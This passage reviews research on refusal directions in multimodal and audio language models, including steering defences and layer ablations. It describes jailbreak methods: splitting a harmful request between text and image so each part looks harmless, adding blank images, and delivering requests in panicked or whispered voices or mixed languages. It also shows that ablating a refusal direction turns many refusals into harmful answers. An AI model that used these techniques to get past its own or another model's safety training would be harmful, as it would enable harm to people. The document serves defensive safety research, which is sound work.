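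In the single-modality forms, the whole request appeared as text, as black lettering on a white image, as a video of such lettering, or as synthetic speech. For the mixed forms, GPT-5 split each request in two. For example, a harmless request for a story about a brave knight became a text asking for a story about the character in the image and an image containing the words "a brave knight". GPT-5 split the harmful requests the same way, so their text looked harmless on its own.

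The team avoided generated illustrations because these can change the meaning, and a check on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B supported that choice. Activations for single-modality versions had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with those for the original text in most layers. For mixed versions, the similarity dipped to about 0.80 in layers 5 to 17 and then recovered to about 0.90. For generated illustrations, it fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 in layers 15 to 27.

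The mixed forms still differ from the others in that they both combine modalities and split the request into pieces. A text-only version with "a brave knight" on a separate line would show how much the splitting matters by itself. The team argues that attackers would split requests anyway, and suggests a future comparison with inputs that repeat the complete request in every modality.

### How often the models refused

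Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful requests presented in a single modality, but to about 75% of those that mixed modalities. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave safe replies to about 50% of the mixed requests. In a separate run without a system prompt, Qwen's safe-reply rate was 78.9% for text with an image, 83.7% for text with audio and 74.2% for text with video.

Wang and colleagues call this measure the refusal success rate, but it also counts harmless off-topic replies. The judge, another language model, saw only the reply. A model that failed to connect the text with the image would probably have written something harmless and been scored as safe. Confusion therefore probably does not explain the drop, and the true refusal rate for mixed inputs may be lower than these figures.

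### Turned a little, shortened a lot

The team next computed a difference-in-means refusal vector for each of several input types, using only Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The table compares these vectors with the text vector. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of the text signal that remains, like the retained component Oppong and colleagues used for languages.

| Input | Cosine with text vector | Length relative to text vector | Signal along text direction |
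|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.89 |
| Audio | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.98 |
| Video | 0.896 | 0.853 | 0.76 |
| Text with image, audio or video | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

A mixed input with a length ratio of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8 keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the signal. Shrinking alone (the length ratio) would have left 0.6, and turning alone (the cosine) would have left 0.8. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the loss can be divided between the two factors. The natural logarithms of 0.6 and 0.8 are −0.51 and −0.22, so shrinking accounts for about 70% of the loss. This share is nearly the same at both ends of the reported ranges.

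Wang and colleagues report a more lopsided split, attributing 88.3% of the variance to magnitude and 9.8% to direction. Variance squares each contribution, which by itself would turn a 70:30 split into about 84:16. The method is also unclear, since the main text describes a decomposition using logarithms, while the appendix adds the variance of activation lengths to the variance of cosines, which are on different scales. The conclusion that magnitude matters more is sound, but when measured on the vectors themselves, the decrease in magnitude accounts for a little over twice as much of the loss as the change in direction, rather than nine times as much.

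Prompts that the model answered could partly explain the shorter vectors, as in Bashkir. But Qwen gave unsafe replies to only about 16 to 26% of the mixed requests. Even if those requests carried no refusal signal, including them in the average would leave at least 74% of the signal, so it was probably weaker in refused requests too. Splitting the requests may also have shortened the vectors, because the text in a harmful mixed prompt closely resembles the text in a harmless one. A May 2026 study of Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model, also found that the refusal signal was strongest for harmful text and weaker for harmful images.

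To see where the signal weakens, the team tracked its strength through the layers:

p(x) = (x − b) · t / (t · t)

Here t is the text refusal vector and b is the average activation for harmless text, so harmless text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1. For single-modality inputs, p stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. For mixed inputs, it reached about 0.95 at layer 12, dropped abruptly, and recovered only to about 0.7. The paper calls this drop "mid-layer dissolution". The pattern suggests that the model detects the harm before the signal fades, which would make these failures similar to the action failures described for low-resource languages.

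However, p uses harmless text as its zero point even for mixed inputs, so it also includes any effect of the picture or sound itself. If the late-layer figure of 0.7 and the vectors in the table come from similar layers, subtracting the table's 0.33 to 0.62 from 0.7 puts harmless mixed requests at roughly 0.1 to 0.4. They would then be slightly closer to refusal than harmless text is, which is the opposite of a general move towards compliance.

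### Strengthening the shared direction

If the signal is mostly too weak, adding more of it should help. The team used singular value decomposition to find a direction shared across modalities, the unit vector u that maximises

Σ (u · vᵢ)²

where the vᵢ are the refusal vectors for the different inputs. Because of the squaring, a vector half as long counts only a quarter as much. The result, which the paper calls the "golden refusal vector", therefore depends mainly on the single-modality vectors.

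They added this direction or the ordinary text vector at layers 15 to 17 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The table shows averages over the three pairings of text with another modality.

| Strength | Vector | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.02 | Text | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.02 | Shared | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | Text | 94.5% | 80.0% |
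| 0.05 | Shared | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| 0.1 | Text | 99.9% | 38.8% |
| 0.1 | Shared | 99.8% | 46.2% |

At the lowest strength, the text vector prevented more than half of the unsafe replies and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 1.5 percentage points. This is better evidence than the cosine similarities that rotation of the refusal direction is not the main problem, because it shows that the later layers respond to the text direction even when the request is mixed. The shared vector did better mainly at the highest strength, but there the model refused more than half of harmless requests.

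The team's full repair, OmniSteer, uses a small network that calculates from the activation how much of the shared vector to add for each prompt and layer. Training pushes activations for harmful requests above one threshold along that vector and keeps those for harmless requests below another. The training data covered text, audio, text with images and text with video, but not combinations of three modalities. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests before and after the repair.

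| Model | Text and image (HoliSafe) | Text and video | Text, image and audio | Text, video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.2 → 85.3 | 57.9 → 100 | 52.5 → 99.9 | 53.7 → 100 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 77.4 → 91.1 | 84.1 → 99.9 | 64.4 → 99.0 | 54.8 → 99.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 54.8 → 90.8 | 34.6 → 97.8 | 25.5 → 40.9 | 58.4 → 54.9 |

The average across all tests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%. The repair also worked on three-modality inputs for Qwen and Baichuan but largely failed for MiniCPM, where one of the two rates fell. Accuracy on OmniBench, a test of general multimodal ability, changed by at most about two points.

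The near-perfect results call for some caution because the team reports no results on harmless requests for video or three-modality inputs, so the models may have refused everything in those formats. Qwen still answered 98.5% of the harmless requests in HoliSafe. On BeaverTails, a text benchmark, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 85.7% to 77.2%.

Replacing the shared vector with the text vector again made little difference, lowering Qwen's rate of safe replies on HoliSafe from 85.3% to 82.5%. Replacing the network with a fixed steering strength did much more harm, since the model then answered only 63.2% of harmless HoliSafe requests. Most of OmniSteer's advantage therefore comes from deciding when to steer, much as it did with the classifier that Aziz and colleagues used in low-resource languages.

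### What a blank picture does

The idea that a picture itself weakens refusal comes from tests of older models. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested harmful questions that a model could answer without looking at the accompanying picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of them as text alone, 61.5% with the original pictures and 56.9% with a blank image. For the 13-billion-parameter version, a blank image raised the rate from 0.7% to 38.5%. The blank image had no content and the text contained the complete request, so splitting a request between text and image can't explain these failures.

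Liu and colleagues argued that images move activations out of the region where the language model learned to refuse. They measured the shift by subtracting the activation for a question alone from the activation for the same question with a meaningless image. Their fix, cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM), removes this shift at every layer. When the shift was computed separately for each question, CMRM reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe replies on the original images from 61.5% to 3.2%. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

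That version of the repair succeeds almost by definition for blank images. Subtracting the shift from the activation with a blank image recovers the activation for the text alone, and the model already refused that text. The results with real pictures are more informative, but the harmful content was still all in the text, so the repair could work even if it lost information from the picture.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, proposed that only part of the shift matters. They compared each picture prompt with a text version that replaced the picture with a caption, to keep the content similar. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a linear probe trained on text prompts distinguished safe from unsafe text with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Its accuracy fell to about 60% on picture prompts, where it labelled roughly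 95% of the safe prompts and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

They concluded that pictures move activations towards the safe side. Another of their results suggests that the signal also shrank, meaning that the harmful and harmless groups moved closer together. A new probe trained on the picture prompts reached only about 65% accuracy. If pictures had only moved or turned the signal, the new probe should have learned a new boundary and done about as well as on text.

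Zou and colleagues then compared the shift with a safety direction, which runs from unsafe to safe text prompts, so it is the reverse of a harmfulness direction. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful prompts that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. But, as with the jailbreak vector, the team had sorted the prompts by outcome, so this difference doesn't show that the shift made the model answer. Blank images also produced a positive cosine similarity.

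Their repair, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction s:

x′ = x − s (m · s) / (s · s)

In this example, x is the activation for the picture prompt, and m is x minus the activation for the caption version. If the safety direction s is (1, 0), the caption version gives (−3, 1) and the picture version gives (1, 4), then m = (4, 3). Removing the part of m along s, which is (4, 0), from x gives (−3, 4). The first coordinate now matches the caption version, and the second keeps what the picture added. The method effectively copies the safety coordinate from a text description, so it depends on the model writing a caption that reveals the danger.

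On MM-SafetyBench, adding images that contained lettering weakened refusal, but adding generated illustrations generally did not. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrases. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate was 49.2% with text alone, 69.3% with lettering, and 45.4% with illustrations. Across five models, illustrations changed the rate by between −4.7 and +2.6 percentage points compared with text. The ShiftDC repair reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate with lettering from 69.3% to 39.7%.

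### How closely the image shift follows the refusal direction

Yin and colleagues measured the image shift in five models at three layers each. For harmful requests that each model refused as text, they subtracted the text-only activation from the activation with a benign image added. In all 15 combinations of model and layer, every request's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. Benign and jailbreak images produced similar average shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75 between the two. The shift therefore seems to depend more on the presence of an image than on its content, as the blank-image results also suggest.

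This shift had an average cosine of 0.35 with a text refusal direction computed from prompts that the model had refused or answered. The cosine ranged from 0.17 to 0.65, many times what random vectors would give. The squared cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, which is 12% for the average cosine and between 3% and 42% across the range. Most of an image's effect on an activation therefore lies outside the text refusal direction.

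Subtracting this "refusal direction" generally made the models refuse more often, so it must run from refusal towards compliance, which makes the sign of the cosine easy to misread. On that reading, images push activations towards compliance in all five models. In Gemma 3, however, D'Incà and colleagues found that safe and unsafe images both had large positive components along a direction that induces refusal. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B may also show a small shift towards refusal, so the direction of the shift may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it.

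The paper gives a probability of about 0.00003 that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance. That calculation treats three layers of the same model as independent evidence, and counting each model once gives a probability of about 0.03.

It is also hard to tell a general shift from a weaker signal, because the team calculated the shift from harmful requests. In the invented example at the start of this section, those requests drop from 1 to 0.5 whether the signal halves or everything moves. Harmless requests would stay at 0 if the signal halved and drop to −0.5 if everything moved. Measuring how far harmless requests move along the text refusal direction when the same blank image is added would distinguish the two.

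Yin and colleagues argue that jailbreak and benign images move activations in nearly the same direction but by different amounts, so magnitude separates them. However, position along that direction separated them with an average AUC of only 0.66. A classifier using the full activation reached about 0.99 and did equally well after the team removed the shared direction, so most of the information that distinguishes the images must lie outside that direction.

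### Defences built on these directions

The same team tested whether subtracting each of several directions would restore refusal, keeping the size of the change equal across directions for each prompt. The table shows refusal rates on jailbreak-image prompts at the deepest of the three layers tested in each model. The third direction is the shift caused by jailbreak images minus the shift caused by benign ones. The last column shows the refusal rate with a strongly worded instruction to ignore the image.

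| Model | No defence | Image shift | Text direction | Jailbreak minus benign shift | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 52.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 27.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5% | 36.9% | 47.7% | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 64.6% | 44.6% | 50.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 52.1% | 89.6% | 47.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 53.2% | 76.6% |

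All the directions helped at these layers, but no defence was best on every model. With only 47 to 65 prompts per cell, differences of about ten points are weak evidence that one defence is better than another. Effects were usually smaller at earlier layers. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the gains do not come just from disturbing the activations. In a separate test, removing the image shift worked significantly better than removing a random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations.

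The results don't show how well the earlier repairs work across models. The paper calls the text direction "CMRM-like" and the difference between image shifts "ShiftDC-like", but neither matches the published method it is named after. CMRM compares the same question with and without a meaningless image, which is closer to the audit's image shift, while ShiftDC uses a caption for each picture.

An image shift computed on LLaVA-1.5-13B also failed to restore refusal in Pixtral-12B, as did the reverse transfer. The two shifts were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.04. As with the direction moved from LLaDA to Llama, these failures show that developers must compute the shift separately for each model, but they don't show that the models handle images differently.

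The team found little loss of accuracy on ordinary image questions, at most 2.6 percentage points for the image shift on the English test. Its figures for the text direction look unreliable because they are identical to those for the image shift in all 30 comparisons, even though the cosine between the two directions was never above 0.65. The accuracy test may have used the same direction for both.

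The size of the problem also depends on how refusal is defined. The main results count stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, and by that measure, removing the image shift raised refusal by an average of 41 percentage points in the separate test. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the replies instead, the gain was only 8 points. This judge also counted indirect refusals and deflections, and by its measure the models already refused 81 to 95% of the jailbreak-image prompts without any defence.

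## Whether speech shares the text refusal direction

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SARSteer* that a direction computed from spoken requests can't make an audio-language model refuse, while one computed from text can. This argument, which they first made in October 2025, is hard to reconcile with the measurements on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in the previous section, where the refusal vectors for speech and text had a cosine of 0.97 and almost the same length. Foo and Lee (2026) later tested the question more directly in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. Their results contradict the claim about speech but support the claim about text.

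Both studies used synthetic speech generated from written requests, so their results mainly concern the words spoken. Tone, accent and background sounds can also affect how a model responds, but there is much less evidence about the activations behind those effects.

### Directions from speech and from a written refusal

Lin's team started with 350 harmful questions. A language model rewrote each one as a safe question with similar wording, so a request to make a fake bank statement became a request to obtain an official one. The team converted the questions to speech and paired every recording with the same written instruction to give detailed steps. They used 100 pairs to compute directions and 250 to test them.

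Two constructions were adapted from text models. The "harmful to safe" vector is the average activation for safe recordings minus the average for harmful ones. The "compliance to refusal" vector is the average for harmful recordings the model refused minus the average for harmful recordings it answered.

For their own method, SARSteer, they kept the harmful recordings but added "I cannot assist with that." to the written instruction. The average change in activation gives a vector v. Adding v to every request could make the model refuse safe ones too, so the team removed the part of v that lies along the main ways in which safe requests differ from one another. They found these by principal component analysis of the safe recordings:

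v′ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the ten main axes of variation, so this ablates ten directions at once from the steering vector instead of the activations. All three methods add a tenth of their vector at each layer while the model generates its reply.

Both speech vectors increased the share of harmful requests that the models answered, while SARSteer reduced it. On Qwen2-Audio, the share rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with the harmful-to-safe vector and to 90.8% with the compliance-to-refusal vector, but fell to 10.8% with SARSteer. On Kimi-Audio, it rose from 15.6% to 72.4% and 30.7%, respectively, and fell to 10.0% with SARSteer.

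The team also tested three newer models. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests, with its refusal rate for safe requests in parentheses. The harmful-refusal rates are calculated from the paper's balanced refusal rate, which is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of safe requests not refused.

| Model | No steering | Harmful to safe | Compliance to refusal | SARSteer |
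|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.6% (0.0%) | 1.6% (0.0%) | 8.4% (0.8%) | 61.2% (0.8%) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 91.6% (1.0%) | 31.2% (0.0%) | 48.8% (2.0%) | 89.6% (1.6%) |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 43.2% (0.4%) | 30.8% (0.0%) | 36.0% (0.8%) | 39.2% (0.8%) |

SARSteer clearly helped Qwen2.5-Omni without making it refuse many safe requests. The other two models refused slightly less often with SARSteer, although they also gave slightly fewer harmful answers, as rated by a judge model. These small differences mean little, because the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "avoid" and "It's important to note", which can also appear in helpful replies.

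SARSteer's step for protecting safe requests didn't work on every model. On MiDashengLM, SARSteer cut harmful answers from 12.8% to zero, but the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and safe requests shrank from 14 percentage points to 6, so it was evidently refusing requests more or less indiscriminately.

### What the failed speech vectors show

The harmful-to-safe vector has the opposite sign to the usual difference in means. Adding it makes a harmful request look more like a safe one, so we would expect the model to refuse less. The fall in refusal from 43.6% to 1.6% on Qwen2.5-Omni could therefore mean that the speech vector was an effective refusal direction added with the wrong sign. Lin and colleagues instead describe the speech vectors as noisy perturbations. They could have tested these explanations by subtracting the vector or by adding a random vector of the same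 length, but they report neither test.

The compliance-to-refusal vector is better evidence for their claim because it has the right sign but still lowered refusal on all three newer models. Uneven groups may partly explain this. If Qwen3-Omni refused the 100 recordings used to compute the vector as often as it refused the test recordings, the average for answered requests came from only about eight recordings. But Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of the test recordings, so its groups should have been more balanced, and the vector failed on it too.

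The failure did not occur in every model. On Voxtral-Mini, the compliance-to-refusal vector reduced harmful answers from 34.0% to 26.8%, while SARSteer reduced them to 30.0%. Both speech vectors also reduced harmful answers on the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which has had no instruction training, but that model barely distinguished harmful requests from safe ones with or without the vectors.

SARSteer's success is also weaker evidence about text directions than it seems. Its vector comes from spoken requests with a written refusal added, much like the vector that Yang and colleagues computed for pictures. The team did not test transfer directly by computing a difference in means between harmful and harmless written requests and applying it to speech.

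### The t-SNE evidence

To explain the failures, the team plotted activations from Qwen2-Audio with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Harmful and safe written requests overlapped in early layers and separated in the middle ones, while harmful and safe recordings were separate at every layer. The team concluded that harmful and safe speech activations share no region through which steering could move a request.

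The plots can't support that conclusion. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it doesn't preserve distances or directions between groups, and its settings can change how far apart the groups appear. Steering doesn't require the groups to overlap. A difference in means is well defined even when the groups are completely separate, and written requests also separate in the middle layers, where text directions usually work best.

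The paper adds a numerical comparison using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of activations have the same internal pattern of similarities. The score between harmful and safe inputs was 0.67 for text but only 0.06 for speech. CKA subtracts each set's average first, so it ignores the distance between the sets. If each safe activation were its harmful partner plus the same vector, the score would be 1, however long that vector was. The low score for speech means that harmful and safe recordings vary in different ways, but it does not show that they are far apart.

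Lin and colleagues suggest that the early and lasting separation arises because the audio encoder has already processed the sound heavily. The separation could also come from how they made the recordings. The harmful and safe groups might differ in voice, volume, pace or length, and the model could represent those differences from its first layer onwards. They name the speech synthesiser for the harmful questions but not for the safe ones, and don't describe matching the recordings for volume or length.

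Their controls mostly test whether the defence is robust. They matched the wording of each pair, repeated the main tests with five random seeds and tried several refusal sentences. They also tested 200 recordings from another benchmark, some with accents, strong emphasis or laughter, but the undefended model answered only three. A more relevant control would be to record the safe questions twice, once with each group's procedure. If the two sets of safe recordings separated in the same plots, harm could not explain that separation.

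### Ablating one layer at a time

Foo and Lee asked whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the added speech components or on the language model behind them. They used 588 harmful requests in 14 categories and paired each with a harmless request about the same subject, such as one asking how security teams contain malware. A synthetic voice read all the requests.

They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral-Mini-3B, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. For each layer tested, they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token of the prompt. They then ablated this direction at every token position, one layer at a time, and rescaled each activation to its original length. The usual method of ablating the direction at all layers together shows whether refusal depends on it, but not at which layers.

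Their measure, G, is a variant of the first-token refusal score that Wang and colleagues used for PolyRefuse. It compares refusal openers, such as "I'm" and "Sorry", only with compliance openers, such as "Sure" and "Here", instead of with all other tokens. For Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 on harmful requests, which corresponds to refusal openers being about 940 times as likely as compliance openers. The table shows how much ablation changed the model's G for four categories of harm that the researchers had not used to compute the directions.

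| Where they ablated the direction | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Module connecting the audio encoder to the language model | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Ablating random directions changed G by at most 0.02. In the other four models, the largest effects also came from middle or late layers of the language model. Setting the encoder's output to zero lowered G by 4.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni, so the speech components still matter. But none of the directions tested at the connecting module had much effect, so refusal seems to depend mostly on the language model that the speech components were attached to.

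Harmful and harmless recordings were almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but ablation there had little effect. Speech directions worked in later layers despite this early separation, which is another reason to doubt the argument from the t-SNE plots.

The size of the effect depends on which harmless requests are used to compute the direction. The original harmless requests followed templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction partly captured phrasing. When Foo and Lee recomputed it using more natural harmless requests, ablation at layer 16 changed G by −1.79 instead of −7.10, still far more than the −0.03 at layer 8. They describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure representation of harm.

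### Exchanging text and speech directions

One refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni was computed from spoken requests and another from the same requests as written text. When the model processed speech, ablating the text direction had 99% of the effect of ablating the speech direction. When it processed text, ablating the speech direction had 73% of the effect of ablating the text direction. The two directions are therefore largely, but not completely, interchangeable.

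The cosine similarity between the text and speech refusal directions was 0.76. By the earlier formula, ablating the text direction leaves 65% of the speech direction's length, but the ablation removed almost all of the speech direction's effect on refusal. Refusal of speech must therefore depend mostly on the part the two directions share.

These results contradict the claim that speech can't supply a useful direction. The speech direction controlled the refusal score for speech, and adding it to harmless recordings raised G by 7.24. Adding its opposite should lower G. This is consistent with what happened when Lin and colleagues added their harmful-to-safe vector to the same model. But Foo and Lee did not rerun SARSteer, so the explanation that its vector had the wrong sign remains untested.

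The exchange was tested on only one model, and only by its effect on the opening word. Changing that word doesn't always change the rest of the reply. Ablating the speech direction lowered G by a similar amount in four models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers on Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% on Voxtral-Mini, 10% on Ultravox and none on DeSTA2.5.

The recordings were also word-for-word readings of the written prompts. A model could convert speech into something like an internal transcript and treat it as text. Refusal would then still be shared, but only for information that a transcript preserves. When tested on 47 paraphrased recordings, the direction kept 75% of its effect, so shared wording can't fully explain it.

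### Losing refusal through harmless training

Speech and text could share a refusal direction but differ in how reliably requests activate it. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, provide some evidence of this. They fine-tuned models on harmless spoken questions, choosing the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests. Audio Flamingo 3 then gave harmful answers to 20.2% of spoken AdvBench requests, up from 7.7%. Training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered the rate to 2.1%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training raised the rate, from 0.2% to 9.4% with speech and 16.4% with text.

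The team computed a direction in Audio Flamingo 3 from 480 spoken requests that the model refused and 40 that it answered, using the same method as for the compliance-to-refusal vector. Fine-tuning on speech weakened the signal along this direction in layers 20 to 26, while fine-tuning on text preserved it. This suggests that a direction computed from speech can track refusal, although the team did not steer the model with it. Their direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is much less reliable because that model answered only one request.

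Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer refuse. They point out that the audio encoder did not change during training, but this shows only that the language model still receives the same information. Stronger evidence is that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful answers on AdvBench close to zero.

### Tone, accent and other sounds

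A spoken request can also sound frightened or angry, which an ordinary transcript doesn't record. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) synthesised 95 harmful requests in six speaking styles without changing the words. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of the requests in a neutral voice, 28 in a whisper, 32 in fast speech, 35 in an angry voice and 38 in a panicked one. The commanding style produced 29 harmful answers, but it also used a different speaker's voice.

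Qian and Li also measured activations along a refusal direction. The average was 0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. Delivery seems to weaken the refusal signal even when the words stay the same. They call this analysis exploratory and give no values for harmless requests, so it isn't clear whether the signal for harm shrank or panic shifted every request away from refusal. Adding the text direction to the model's activations on panicked recordings would show whether it still triggers refusal.

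Some changes of delivery matter less. In the small test by Lin and colleagues, the same model answered two of 50 harmful requests that included laughter and none of 50 spoken in altered accents. Qian and Li had three people record 20 requests each, and the model gave harmful answers to 25 of the 60 panicked recordings. They report no rate for the same people speaking neutrally.

The evidence on accents comes from models' replies. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes work in which synthetic non-native accents led to more harmful answers than native ones. It also covers studies of emotion, age and gender.

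*VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often answered as usual when only the speaker's voice or background sounds revealed a risk. Leading models could usually identify the clue when asked about it, and responded appropriately when the risk was stated in words. This resembles the action failures described for low-resource languages. There seem to be no published tests of whether a text refusal direction affects responses to non-speech sounds.

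### Speech in several languages

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on spoken versions of 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It also included requests that mixed two languages, as bilingual speakers often do. Native speakers checked the translations and recordings. The table shows averages across the models.

| Spoken request | Refused | Off-topic reply | Harmful answer |
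|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing two languages other than English lowered refusal by about 12 percentage points compared with one language. About three-fifths of the lost refusals became off-topic replies, and the rest became harmful answers. Misunderstanding was evidently part of the problem, since off-topic replies to harmless requests also rose, from 4.6% to 16.7%. But the team points out that misunderstanding alone should reduce harmful answers, whereas these became more common. Voxtral-Small answered about half of the harmful requests that mixed two non-English languages and handled more than two-thirds of the matching harmless ones correctly.

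*SpeechJBB* has no written versions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from speech. An earlier study, *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), compared speech with text. In German, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time in speech and 3.9% in text, while in English the rates were 2.0% and 2.4%. The gap between German and English was about 10 percentage points in speech but less than 2 in text. In Portuguese, speech and text had nearly the same rate, so speech doesn't always widen the gap between languages.

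No published study appears to compute a refusal direction from speech in one language and test it in another. Transfer between languages in text and between text and speech in English doesn't guarantee transfer when both language and modality change. Foo and Lee measured a cosine of 0.76 between the English text and English speech directions. If the German speech direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the English speech direction, its cosine with the English text direction could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97, depending on whether the two changes turn the direction the same way or partly cancel out. Ablating the English text direction while a model processes harmful requests in spoken German would test the combination directly.

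## What counts as a shared direction

Foo and Lee replaced a speech direction with a text direction and lost almost none of the effect, although the cosine between the two was only 0.76. Whether two directions count as shared depends partly on the test. Oppong and colleagues compared the angles between vectors, Aziz and colleagues checked whether a direction from some languages could sort prompts in others, and Wang and colleagues ablated a direction from one language while the model answered in another. A pair of languages or modalities can pass one test and fail another, so some of the disagreements are smaller than they seem.

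### Three tests of sharing

A high cosine similarity between two difference-in-means vectors shows that harmful requests differ from harmless ones in much the same way in both settings. It doesn't show that later layers respond to that difference, which could be mostly a difference in topic.

A second test is decodability. A signal is decodable if a classifier can detect it from the activations, and it is shared in this sense if a classifier trained in one setting also works in another. Successful transfer shows that the activations in both settings encode the information in a similar form, but the model may not use it.

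Causal tests take a direction found in one language or modality and ablate or add it while the model works in another. Ablation is stronger evidence, because if it stops refusals, they depended on the direction, whereas adding the direction shows only that later layers can respond to it.

Cosine similarity, decoding and ablation can give different impressions of how much two directions share. In the earlier example, the harmful and harmless averages are ten units apart and activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Suppose those averages come from another language, and a direction from English has a modest cosine of 0.35 with the line between them. The groups are still 3.5 standard deviations apart along the English direction, which gives an almost perfect AUC of 0.99. But ablating that direction leaves 94% of the length of the other language's vector, so it may have no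 effect, depending on which part of the vector refusal relies on.

Amharic on Qwen2.5-7B is a real example of this. Oppong and colleagues found a cosine of −0.04 between the Amharic and English refusal directions. Their linear probe, trained on English prompts, was relatively confident that harmful Amharic prompts were unsafe, particularly on Qwen and Mistral. That confidence means little unless the probe also rates safe Amharic prompts as safe. Aziz and colleagues calibrated a classifier with Amharic examples, and it labelled 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts as harmful. For 52.1% of all the harmful prompts, the classifier was right and their method added the refusal direction, but Qwen still didn't refuse. Amharic thus fails the geometric test, seems to pass the decoding test and only partly passes the causal one.

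The mismatch is different for Bashkir on Qwen2.5-14B. The Bashkir refusal direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one at the layer Ivanova used, yet ablating the English direction removed 81% of the Bashkir refusals.

### How large a cosine has to be

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed one is typically about 0.016 in size. If the random vector has length 1, this cosine is its coordinate along the fixed vector. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/4,096 on average, and a typical coordinate is about 1/64, or 0.016. The typical cosine is 0.026 for a model with 1,536 dimensions and 0.014 for one with 5,120.

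Yin and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.35 between the image shift and a text refusal direction. This is about 22 times the typical random value, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But only about 12% of one vector's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the other. Both descriptions are correct, so a paper can make the same result sound like strong or weak sharing by choosing which one to report.

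Random vectors also set too low a baseline, because real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and many contrasts between prompts will involve the same few. If such contrasts were spread evenly over only eight dimensions, two unrelated ones would typically have a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35. This example shows how much the baseline depends on the number of dimensions, though nobody has shown that the true number is that small.

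Random vectors are weak controls in steering experiments for a similar reason. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, Yin and colleagues found that subtracting the image shift raised refusal from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. This shows that not every change of that size restores refusal. However, the random vector also hardly changed the model's next-token scores. A vector that has little effect on later layers can't show whether the image shift's effect is specific to refusal.

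### Shuffled labels and unrelated concepts

A better baseline keeps the real activations but shuffles the harmful and harmless labels. Researchers would split the prompts into two groups at random and compute the difference in means as usual. Repeating this many times, with separate shuffles for English and Thai, would show how large a cosine between the English and Thai directions arises just from the way activations vary.

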